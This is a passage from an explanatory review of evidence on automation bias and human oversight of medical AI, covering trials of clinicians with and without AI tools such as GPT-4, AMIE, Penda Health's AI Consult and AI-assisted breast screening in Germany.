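Beginners may still fall for false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (weak bulges in an artery) on brain scans. When the AI wrongly flagged an aneurysm, the share of readings in which inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. It fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced ones. The result for very experienced readers is tentative, because there were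 only 30 such readings at each level and the AI's errors did sway experienced readers in Dratsch and colleagues' study.

### Doctors trained to question the AI

One response is to teach doctors how AI goes wrong. In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. In the trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors had access to error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

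Doctors with error-free ChatGPT recommendations scored 85% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed set scored 73%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points overall and 18 points for the doctors' first-choice diagnosis alone. These averages cover all six cases, so if the harm was confined to the three flawed ones, the loss on those was about twice as large. It would be larger among doctors who read the bad advice, because only about 70% in each group chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

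The trial shows that wrong advice can still mislead doctors after 20 hours of training. The training may still have helped, because there was no untrained group for comparison. There was also no group working without AI, so part of the gap between the two groups comes from good advice helping one rather than bad advice harming the other.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice reduced their accuracy to well below what they achieved without AI.

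### Unsafe doses in intensive care

Doctors did much better in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025). The study used a mock ward with a mannequin, working monitors, a paper chart and a nurse played by one of the researchers. Each of 38 intensive care doctors assessed six patients with sepsis and prescribed fluids and a blood-pressure drug. They then saw a dose that they believed an AI had recommended, and could revise their own. Finally, they said whether they would stop the AI's dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. Four of the six recommendations were safe and two were dangerous.

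The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe doses and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92% for unsafe doses because it also counts doctors who did not stop the dose but asked for a senior colleague's opinion, on the assumption that the colleague would probably have stopped it. The 29% for safe doses does not include such requests, so it is not comparable with the 92%.

If each stop counted as an override, these rates would put the break-even point at an AI error rate of about 26%. But a doctor who stops a safe dose usually replaces it with another reasonable one, since there is no agreed correct dose in sepsis. A false override here probably does far less harm than a missed error, so review would be worthwhile at a much lower error rate.

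The most likely reason these doctors caught so many more errors than the mammogram readers is that the errors were extreme. The researchers defined an unsafe recommendation as a drastic overdose or underdose, such as a large increase in a blood-pressure drug for a patient whose pressure was already high. A doctor can recognise that as dangerous without knowing the ideal dose. The doctors also had no time pressure, took around seven minutes per patient, and knew that nobody had yet tested the AI prospectively on patients.

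Even so, they would have let about 13 of the 76 unsafe doses go ahead. Some of those cases may reflect honest disagreement. The companion paper, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, reports 93% agreement with the safe and unsafe labels when the researchers tested the scenarios on other doctors beforehand.

The 19 doctors whose gaze the researchers could track fixated on the AI's screen about 37% more often when its recommendation was unsafe than when it was safe. But they did not look back at the chart, the monitor or the patient any more often. They seem to have judged the dose against what they already had in mind. That works when the dose is obviously wrong for the patient, but a doctor might only notice a subtle error by going back to the chart.

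Doctors with less than five years' experience in intensive care asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for their seniors. As a result, they stopped or escalated about as many unsafe doses as the seniors did, but a junior doctor working alone at night would not have the protection of a second opinion.

### Time pressure

Few experiments have varied how much time the reviewer has. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of cells in tissue images that were tumour cells. They judged 20 images alone and, two weeks later, judged the same images with a real AI's estimate on the screen. Half of the images in each round had a time limit. Laboratories need at least 25% tumour cells for direct DNA sequencing, so the researchers counted an answer as correct if it fell on the right side of that threshold.

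The AI made the experts more accurate overall. But in 7% of the aided estimates, an expert who had been right without the AI switched to the wrong side of the threshold after seeing a wrong AI estimate. The total includes estimates where the AI was right, so the rate when the AI was wrong must have been higher.

Time pressure made these switches worse but not more common. When rushed, the experts gave more weight to the AI and ended up further from the true percentage. More experienced experts relied less on the AI, as did those who were more confident in their unaided estimates.

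*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports a similar result outside medicine. Participants decided whether faces matched, with help from an automated system, and followed the system more when they had the least time. They were not significantly more likely to accept its errors under that time pressure, but the system made so few errors that the experiment could easily have missed an effect.

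Relying more on the machine can be reasonable. In the face-matching experiment, time pressure made people worse at the task when they worked alone, so the system helped them most when they were most rushed. But a hurried person also has less chance to find out when the machine is wrong.

*How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making* measured that loss directly, without any AI. Participants answered clinical questions, then answered them again with a tool for searching the medical literature. Under low time pressure, searching raised the share of correct answers from 36% to 65%. Under high time pressure, it raised the share only from 31% to 41%, a gain nearly two-thirds smaller. A doctor would also look things up to check an unfamiliar recommendation from an AI.

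These experiments test short deadlines rather than a heavy workload. None of the medical experiments with AI described here gave a participant more than 60 cases, and none added the phone calls, patients and unrelated alerts that compete for a clinician's attention. They therefore can't show how the detection rate changes between the tenth output of the day and the three-hundredth.

### Whether it matters that the advice came from AI

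Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. If so, experiments like these may reveal nothing specific to AI. A doctor who reads a wrong diagnosis in a colleague's referral letter might be misled just as easily.

To test the objection properly, researchers would have to give the same wrong advice to several groups, with one group believing it came from an AI and another believing it came from a colleague. None of the main experiments above did this. Schlicker and colleagues compared AI advice given before the doctor's own answer with AI advice given after it, and Qazi and colleagues compared wrong AI advice with right AI advice.

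The indirect evidence is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people typically moved about 30% of the way from their own estimate towards someone else's advice. In another study, general practitioners estimating patients' cancer risk moved about 54% of the way towards an AI's figure. This suggests AI advice may carry more weight, but the tasks and participants differed. Festor and colleagues also cite earlier work in which AI advice influenced decisions more than human advice did.

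Their own experiment included bad advice from a human. After one of the two unsafe recommendations, the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to talk the doctor out of stopping it. Only two of the 38 doctors, both junior, switched from stopping an unsafe dose to accepting it. This isn't good evidence that people resist bad human advice better than bad AI advice, because the doctors had already committed to a decision when the nurse spoke, and doctors don't normally take prescribing advice from a nurse as they might from a specialist.

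These experiments don't establish that doctors are especially prone to being misled by machines, because a careless colleague might have caused the same mistakes. That objection is much less useful as a defense of case-by-case review. If a radiologist misses 61% of the cancers that an AI failed to mark, those patients are no safer because a colleague might have misled the radiologist too.

AI differs from a human colleague in how often it gives advice. A radiologist might ask a colleague about a few difficult scans in a day, whereas an AI can offer an opinion on every scan. Even if each wrong opinion is no more persuasive than a colleague's, the radiologist may see many more of them.

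### Remedies that researchers have tried

Schlicker and colleagues expected cognitive forcing to protect doctors from the AI's errors. To test this, they had 24 participants classify each heart sound before seeing the AI's answer, while another 24 saw the answer before hearing the sound. Overall, forcing brought no benefit. In the last block, the participants who classified the sounds first got 52% correct, compared with 65% for the others.

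A loss of confidence may explain this result. As the AI got worse, these participants rated themselves less sure of their own first answers, although those answers were as accurate as before. Their confidence in themselves dropped sooner than their trust in the AI. Cognitive forcing shows a doctor that they and the AI disagree, but not which of them is wrong. A doctor who has heard that the AI is 96% accurate may reasonably conclude that the mistake is their own.

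The intensive care doctors also prescribed a dose before they saw the AI's, and they rejected most of the dangerous ones. They may have had better reason to be confident, since they could see that a dose was extreme. Making clinicians decide first may therefore help when they are sure of their own judgement and add little when they are not. This is a guess, because everyone in the intensive care experiment prescribed first, so there was no comparison group.

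A more promising remedy is to tell doctors which outputs to doubt. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained doctors six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three. Half of the doctors saw only the recommendations. The others also saw two behavioural nudges, which change how a choice is presented but leave the person free to decide. One was a reminder of how accurate ChatGPT is on standard medical tests, and the other was a coloured light beside each recommendation.

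According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, three language models each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the average sets the light's colour. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is above that but below 100%, and green if all three models are completely confident. Qazi and colleagues report that doctors who had the nudges scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit could be substantial or very small.

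The planted errors may have made the light seem more reliable than it would be in practice. GPT-5.1 produced the recommendations and was also one of the three models that rated them. A model may easily spot an error that a researcher has inserted into its text, because it would not have made that error itself. It may be as confident in its own mistake when rating it as it was when making it, and similar models may miss it too. The doctor would then see a green light next to a wrong diagnosis. A trial that used the model's own errors would show how often this happens.

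Explanations are another popular idea. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared three formats for GPT-4's answers in an experiment with 101 American radiologists and 20 real cases. One group worked without AI. The others saw a single diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The mistakes were GPT-4's own, rather than errors the researchers planted.

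Radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, while those who saw a single diagnosis or a list of possible diagnoses showed no clear improvement. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning followed it 30% of the time, about as often as those who saw a single diagnosis (25% to 31%). Those who saw the list adopted its wrong first choice far more often, in 63% to 80% of cases. The list seems to have made radiologists less open to other diagnoses, although listing alternatives is meant to keep them open.

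The advantage of step-by-step reasoning may partly reflect GPT-4's higher accuracy in that format. It got 16 of the 20 cases right, compared with 15 for the single diagnosis and 13 for the first choice on the list. The groups therefore had different errors to catch, and only four to seven each. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning no longer gave a significant advantage. Radiologists scored 94% with it and 96% with the list.

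Other results give little reason to rely on explanations for catching errors. Doctors in the intensive care experiment could see four kinds of explanation on the screen, but they looked at them no more when the advice was dangerous than when it was safe. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that in a study of nearly 800 people who used an AI for skin conditions, fluent explanations made laypeople trust the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Clinical training greatly reduced that effect but did not remove it.

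### Error rates in the laboratory and in practice

In all of these experiments, the AI was wrong far more often than a hospital would accept. It was wrong about 30% of the mammograms in Dratsch and colleagues' main set, a third of the intensive care patients, 47% of the Nottingham mammograms, and half of the heart sounds. The high error rates keep the number of cases manageable. If an AI were wrong 1% of the time, each radiologist would have to read 1,200 mammograms to see the 12 errors that Dratsch and colleagues included in 40.

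Sánchez (2026) reviewed this research in *Augmentation or erosion?* and concluded that it does not establish how large or lasting the harm from relying on AI is. The detection rates in these experiments could be too high or too low. Frequent errors give people a reason to stay suspicious, and rare targets are harder to spot, as Evans and colleagues showed with radiologists. By that logic, clinicians would catch a smaller share of AI errors in practice than in the experiments.

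Planted errors may also be easier to notice than real ones. A researcher can attach a wrong answer to an easy case, whereas a real AI tends to fail on difficult cases, where the clinician may struggle too. The Nottingham experiment avoided this problem by using a commercial AI's own misses, and its readers found only 39% of them.

On the other hand, clinicians at work have information that these experiments withheld. Schlicker and colleagues' participants could not examine the patient or see any vital signs. A doctor with a real patient can also order another test or wait a day. Participants may be less careful because they know that no patient will suffer if they are wrong, though knowing that they are being tested may also make them more alert than usual.

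These experiments also can't show whether review makes a particular AI safer, because the researchers choose the error rate. That would take a trial with real AI output. Measuring how often clinicians catch rare errors would take another kind of experiment, which none of the studies described here ran. Researchers would slip a few wrong AI outputs on old cases into clinicians' ordinary work over several months, as Evans and colleagues did with cancers.

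## Trials of clinicians, AI and the two together

A trial with real AI output can compare clinicians alone, clinicians with AI, and AI alone. Clinicians with AI usually do better than clinicians without it. Many trials don't test AI alone, so they can't show whether the clinician should make the final decision.

### Written cases, from GPT-4 to GPT-5

In the best-known trial, from 2024, Goh and colleagues asked 50 physicians to diagnose six written cases using their usual reference sources, either with or without GPT-4. Median scores for diagnostic reasoning were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −4 to 8 percentage points, so GPT-4 may have helped a little or done slight harm. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. That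 comparison was exploratory, but it attracted attention because doctors had gained so little from a tool that outperformed them.

In a trial of treatment decisions involving 92 physicians, GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 points on five written cases, though each case took about two minutes longer.

One explanation for the 2024 result was that the doctors didn't know how to question the model. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested a remedy on the same kind of cases. GPT-4 was instructed to analyse each case itself, then compare its reasoning with the clinician's and point out where the two disagreed. The 70 clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they answered before seeing the AI's analysis, and 85% when they saw it first. The AI alone averaged 87%. The redesign removed most of the gap, but clinicians using the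 AI still did not measurably outperform the AI alone.

Answering before seeing the AI's analysis is a form of cognitive forcing, but it didn't improve scores here. Clinicians who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who answered first. One reason may be that the AI was copying the clinicians. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it was given them beforehand, and 3% of the time when it went first. A second opinion is less useful if it isn't independent, so a hospital could have the AI analyse the case without the doctor's answer, and show the doctor the result after they have answered.

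*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger model, GPT-5, and harder cases. The 97 participants, mostly French kidney specialists, could name up to three diagnoses per case. They included the correct diagnosis 37% of the time without AI and 58% of the time with it, while GPT-5 alone scored 77%.

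Participants in the AI group answered each case, saw GPT-5's suggestion, and could then revise. In 178 responses, the participant was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. Participants corrected 85 of these and left 93 wrong. Only one of the 69 answers that started out right became wrong after a bad suggestion. The main problem here was clinicians rejecting good advice, whereas in the experiments with planted errors it was clinicians accepting bad advice. The 93 answers left wrong make up more than a third of all GPT-5's correct suggestions, and would have been false overrides if the participants had been reviewing its answers.

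The AI group's first answers were also unexpectedly poor, with 25% correct compared with 37% in the group without AI. Participants may have tried less hard because they knew help was coming. If so, making clinicians answer first doesn't guarantee a serious answer.

### Errors that doctors and AI share

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports a trial in which 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In about half of them, an assistant built on GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses. One of the three authors works for the company that makes the assistant. Doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three 75% of the time with the assistant and 62% without it, and consultations with it took about 11% longer.

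When doctors used the assistant and its leading suggestion was wrong, their first diagnosis agreed with it 57% of the time. In unassisted consultations, where the assistant ran in the background and doctors couldn't see its suggestions, they still agreed with the wrong ones 40% of the time. Most of the agreement therefore probably came from doctors and the AI making the same mistakes, not from automation bias. The remaining difference of 17 points could be due to chance after adjustment.

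This is a rare measurement of how often doctors and AI make the same errors. It means that even a doctor uninfluenced by the AI would have made about two in five of its errors. The cases were deliberately difficult, so the overlap might be smaller in an ordinary clinic.

The assistant seemed to help doctors most on the hardest cases and to make them slightly worse on the easiest. But Cusacovich and colleagues defined a hard case as one that the unassisted doctors got wrong, which exaggerates this pattern. If those doctors did badly on a case by chance, the assisted doctors would probably have done better on it even with a useless tool.

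| Trial | Model | Clinicians alone | Clinicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 16 points above clinicians alone |
| Everett and colleagues | GPT-4 with special instructions | 75% | 82% or 85%, depending on who went first | 87% |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | GPT-4o | 62% | 75% | No significant difference from clinicians with or without AI |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | GPT-5 | 37% | 58% | 77% |

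In none of these trials did clinicians with AI clearly beat the AI alone. The models tested were all weaker than those available in late 2026, so the AI alone would probably score higher today, and it's unclear whether clinicians using it would match its score.

However, a written case contains the relevant facts and little else, which suits a language model. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review of 4,609 studies of language models in medicine. Only 19 of the studies that used real-world data were randomised trials. In head-to-head comparisons, the models outperformed people 33% of the time, and less often as the tasks became more realistic and the clinicians more experienced.

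### Cardiologists working with AMIE

The best evidence for keeping a clinician in charge comes from a trial of the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE), an experimental medical system from Google. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 107 real patients from a Stanford clinic for inherited heart disease. Two general cardiologists assessed each patient from the records, and one of them, chosen at random, could use AMIE, then running on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Specialists in inherited heart disease compared the two assessments without knowing which cardiologist had access to AMIE.

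The specialists preferred the assessment made with AMIE in 47% of cases and the one made without it in 33%, and called the rest a tie. They found clinically significant errors in 13% of the assessments made with AMIE and 24% of those made without it. Important content was missing from 18% of the assessments made with AMIE and 37% of the others.

The cardiologists also reported that AMIE made up something clinically significant in seven of the 107 cases (6.5%). In one case, it described abnormal muscle ridges in the heart that were not in the scan report, and withdrew the claim when the cardiologist questioned it. O'Sullivan and colleagues conclude that cardiologists catch most fabrications. Any they missed did not cancel out AMIE's benefits, since the cardiologists who used it made about half as many serious errors as those who did not.

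The 6.5% figure counts only the fabrications that cardiologists noticed, so it doesn't show what share they caught. They noticed seven, which would be only half of the total if they missed another seven. The trial also didn't compare the cardiologists' work with AMIE's. AMIE had filled in the same assessment form for every patient, so the specialists could have graded those forms too. Without that comparison, the trial shows that cardiologists do better with AMIE than without it, but not how AMIE alone would compare. O'Sullivan and colleagues say they did not test autonomous use, which they consider premature.

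These cardiologists probably still added something, because they had information that AMIE lacked. AMIE received only the written test reports, while the cardiologists could open the original scans and recordings. In one case, the reports gave two different measurements of how well a heart was pumping, and AMIE treated one as an error. The cardiologist checked the chart and found that both were right, because the patient had been treated between the tests.

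Only nine cardiologists took part, and they worked on old cases with no patients waiting. The specialists who graded their work came from the centre that had helped to develop AMIE's instructions, though different specialists did the development work.

### Reviewing an AI's interview afterwards

An AI could also interview the patient alone and leave the decisions to a doctor who reads the interview later. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested this with patient actors in 60 scenarios. A version of AMIE called g-AMIE took the history by text chat but was not allowed to give patients a diagnosis or advice. It wrote a structured note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafted a message to the patient. An experienced primary care doctor could read the full transcript, edit the note, and either send the message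 or ask for a follow-up consultation.

For comparison, early-career doctors and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants did the same interviews under the same rules. The reviewing doctors did not know who had conducted each interview.

Reviewing g-AMIE's work took about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. At that rate, a doctor could deal with five patients in the time that three used to take, which is useful but a much smaller gain than letting the AI work alone would bring. The reviewers found the work mentally demanding, partly because g-AMIE's notes were long.

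They approved the message to the patient, with or without edits, in 93% of scenarios. Independent doctors judged that the edits improved g-AMIE's diagnosis in about four of the 60 scenarios and worsened it in 13. When the interviewer was human, edits improved the diagnosis more often, in 20% of scenarios for the early-career doctors and 17% for the other group. This fits the break-even condition, because g-AMIE's first-choice diagnosis was right 82% of the time, compared with 53% and 63% for the human groups.

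Some of the harmful edits may not have been real mistakes. Reviewers often shortened g-AMIE's notes by deleting its reasons for a diagnosis, and the independent doctors may have marked the notes down for that. The reviewers also could not question patients directly, and some said this limited what they could do.

The evidence on whether reviewers miss errors is mixed. About 12.5% of g-AMIE's notes contained invented or misremembered details, compared with 21% and 14% in the two human groups. Vedadi and colleagues examined the edits qualitatively and report that reviewers consistently corrected these details. Yet the independent doctors approved of the reviewer's final decision in only half of g-AMIE's scenarios, and their most common complaint was that the reviewer had not edited the note appropriately.

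Omissions are harder for a reviewer to fix. G-AMIE asked about 64% of the warning symptoms that examiners had listed for each scenario, more than either human group did. A reviewer who reads the transcript the next day sees only the answers to the questions g-AMIE asked. To learn about the other symptoms, the reviewer has to notice that they are missing and contact the patient, which uses up the time the arrangement was meant to save.

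### AMIE with real patients

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE with patients instead of actors. Between April and November 2025, 100 people with urgent appointments at a Boston clinic first chatted with AMIE, which now ran on the Gemini 2.5 models. A doctor watched every chat live and could stop it if there was a risk of harm. This put a human on the loop, but it required a doctor's full attention for each conversation.

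The supervisors did not have to stop any of the 100 chats. They spoke to patients about the content three times, once to correct AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. The true rate of chats that need stopping could still be as high as about 3%. The clinic had also excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health complaints, so its patients were at lower risk than those in an open service would be.

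AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its first choice matched it in 56%. Doctors who didn't know the source rated AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans about as good and as safe as the treating doctors', but found its plans less practical and less cost-effective. The clinic gave the treating doctors AMIE's transcript and list before the visit, so the study didn't compare AMIE with unaided doctors. This may also have inflated AMIE's measured accuracy. No test confirmed the final diagnosis in about half of the cases, so AMIE was often judged against the opinion of a doctor who might have read its suggestions.

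In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, doctors reported having had no chance to look at the transcript or summary of the AI's interview before seeing the patient. A plan that relies on doctors reading the interview has to allow for visits when they don't.

### Studies cited in favour of AI alone

The case for AI alone, as in the JAMA dispute, rests partly on studies in which AI questions patients directly. In one, Zeltzer and colleagues examined 461 virtual urgent-care visits with K Health, an online clinic whose AI interviews patients and suggests a diagnosis and treatment before they see a doctor. Physician judges rated the AI's recommendations optimal or reasonable in 86% of cases and the doctors' decisions in 79%. Shahriar describes the study in detail in *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*.

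The 461 visits were a selected group. The researchers began with 1,023 visits and kept the 733 with common complaints, mostly respiratory or urinary. They then removed visits with incomplete records, and another 133, about a fifth of those remaining, because the AI was not confident enough to recommend anything. The doctors still had to treat the patients in those 133 visits.

The judges knew which recommendations came from the AI, and eight of the study's authors were K Health employees. Judging was hard even for these simple complaints. In 114 of the 199 visits where the doctor and the AI differed, the first two judges were at least two grades apart on a four-grade scale, so a third judge joined them. A modest preference for the AI among the judges could explain a seven-point gap. The doctors may also have seen the AI's advice before they decided, so the study doesn't show how they would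 have done without it.

Zeltzer and colleagues concluded that a well-designed tool could improve decisions about common complaints. Their study supports dividing cases between the AI and doctors more than it supports removing doctors, because the AI handled the cases it was confident about and passed on the rest. A proper test of that arrangement would have to track patients' later health.

AMIE's high scores for taking histories come mostly from patient actors. In Vedadi and colleagues' study, the actors preferred g-AMIE to both human groups for listening and empathy. But the clinicians had to interview by typing, which they hadn't been trained to do, and weren't allowed to offer a diagnosis, although they normally would. Vedadi and colleagues say the study probably underestimates what clinicians can do.

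In the Oxford study that Wachter relied on, Bean and colleagues (2026) got a much less favourable result with members of the public. Participants read a medical scenario and used a chatbot to work out what might be wrong and where to seek help. When given the scenarios directly, the chatbots named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People using the chatbots did so less than 35% of the time, which was no better than people without one.

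Emanuel and Baker-Butler reasonably object that the participants were describing someone else's symptoms, since a person who is actually ill can answer follow-up questions that the scenario doesn't cover. But the same objection applies to AMIE's studies with actors, who also work from a script. The larger difference is probably who leads the conversation. Bean and colleagues' participants had to decide what to tell a general-purpose chatbot, whereas AMIE chooses what to ask. The models Bean and colleagues tested also date from 2024. Their study gives strong reason not to assume that a model's score on written cases will carry over to conversations with patients. It provides little evidence about whether a doctor should check the result, because no doctor took part.

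### AI that checks the clinician

Some tools reverse the roles, so that the AI checks for the clinician's errors, much as automatic emergency braking backs up a driver. Boredom does not impair the AI's monitoring, and the clinician keeps practising the whole job.

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, built a tool of this kind called AI Consult. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. AI Consult uses GPT-4o to read the record as the clinical officer types. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern, and a red pop-up for a serious one. The clinical officer has to acknowledge a red alert but may ignore its advice.

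*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how much the timing of alerts mattered. Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinical officer had often explained the plan to the patient and was reluctant to take it back. The final version runs each time the clinical officer finishes a section of the record and returns a result in under three seconds on average.

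Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits in early 2025, comparing clinical officers who had AI Consult with those who didn't. Physicians who read a sample of the records, without knowing which group they came from, found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis. The physicians judged only what the clinical officers had written down, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. The largest reduction, 32%, was in history-taking errors, where better notes would make the most difference. Slightly fewer patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better at follow-up (3.8% against 4.3%), but the difference could be due to chance.

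In the first month, clinical officers largely ignored the red alerts and left serious problems uncorrected almost as often as colleagues who couldn't see the alerts. They acted on more alerts after Penda coached them, appointed enthusiasts in each clinic, and told each person how they ranked against their peers. They also began to avoid the errors that triggered alerts. The share of visits with a red alert fell from 45% to 35% during the study, which is the opposite of deskilling, at least over a few months.

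A randomised trial followed in the same clinics between April and July 2025. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), enrolled 9,691 patients and measured treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinical officers, the result favoured the AI group, but it was compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Written diagnoses and treatment plans were again better in the AI group. This is the Kenyan trial that Ranji cites as a warning against judging AI by such measures.

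In this trial, as in the nephrology trial, the AI was usually right but clinicians often didn't act on its advice, which may be where the benefit was lost. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinical officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought their response was unjustified in 72% of cases. Penda's earlier coaching and rankings may have made a difference, since the trial added no incentives to use the tool.

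A patient whose clinician ignores a good alert is no worse off than without the tool. Having the AI alert clinicians is therefore safer than asking them to catch the AI's errors, where a lapse in attention lets through an error the AI introduced. But the AI can improve care only when clinicians act on its alerts. The panel's review can't show how many errors AI Consult marked green.

Michigan Public (2026) reports one case in which a clinician and AI worked well together. Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest that suggested a heart defect, and a specialist confirmed it. Njeri credits AI Consult and says, "That's something I would have missed on any other day." The AI could help only because Njeri was there to examine the infant with a stethoscope. Serious cases like this are rare in primary care, which makes any effect on them hard to measure.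 Agweyu and colleagues estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest change in hospital admissions and deaths.

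## Breast screening with AI in large programmes

Breast screening is the best-measured case of partial automation in medicine. It is one of the few areas where studies of AI have included more than 100,000 patients. Screening programmes check every woman for the same disease, and a few years later they can count the cancers they missed.

### Double reading and where AI enters it

In most organised European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* explains that if they disagree, or if both see something suspicious, colleagues usually discuss the case and decide whether to recall the woman. Two readers still miss many cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites detection rates of about 70% to 72% in the German programme between 2011 and 2016.

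Double reading also takes a lot of radiologists' time, most of it spent on normal scans. The UK has 30% fewer clinical radiologists than it needs, and the shortfall is expected to reach 40% by 2028, according to *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*.

AI can replace one of the two people who read each mammogram. RSNA reports a Danish simulation with more than 249,000 mammograms, in which replacing the first reader nearly halved the number of readings without reducing cancer detection. Replacing the second reader saved as much work but slightly lowered sensitivity. AI can also sort mammograms by risk, so that two radiologists read the high-risk ones and one or none reads the rest.

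Two further uses of the software keep both radiologists. It can tag a scan as normal before a radiologist opens it, or it can warn a radiologist who has already judged a scan normal if it rates that scan as highly suspicious. The tag puts the radiologist in the position of a level 2 driver, while the warning works more like automatic emergency braking. The German PRAIM study used both.

### How PRAIM compared reading with and without AI

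*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) is a study of 461,818 women at 12 German sites from July 2021 to February 2023. Software from Vara, a company that employs some of the authors, tagged 56.7% of the scans as normal and set a warning, called the safety net, for the most suspicious 1.5%. The design follows Leibig and colleagues' scheme for dividing mammograms, except that radiologists still read every scan.

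The study did not assign women to groups at random. A scan was counted in the AI group if at least one of its two readers submitted the report from Vara's viewer. Radiologists chose a viewer for each scan, and they could already see the normal tag in their worklist when they did. Some read all the tagged scans in Vara's viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because it had a better zoom. As a result, the AI group had a higher proportion of easy scans (59.4% had a normal tag, against 53.3% in the comparison group) and could be expected to contain fewer cancers.

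The researchers had not foreseen this and had to change their analysis. They estimated how likely each pair of readers was to use Vara's viewer for a tagged or untagged scan, and gave the most weight to scans that were about as likely to be read with the viewer as without it.

| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, before correction | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, after correction | 6.7 | 5.7 |
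| Women recalled, before correction | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled, after correction | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After the correction, radiologists in the AI group found 17.6% more cancers (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%) and recalled about the same number of women. This result depends heavily on the correction, which more than doubled the advantage in detection and removed a clear disadvantage in recalls. Other correction methods gave similar answers. The researchers also ran a placebo test, which should show no effect if the correction works. It showed a difference of 0.8%, but the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a moderate bias is still possible.

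The safety net provides better evidence, because its effect can be counted directly. It warned radiologists about 2,233 scans they had just judged normal. They changed their minds on 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and the detection of 204 cancers. That is 0.8 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, close to the corrected difference of 1.0 per 1,000 between the groups. The second reader might have caught a few of these cancers anyway, but most of the gain probably came from the warnings.

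More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk duct and in some women never would. The rise in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance.

### Sixteen seconds for a scan tagged normal

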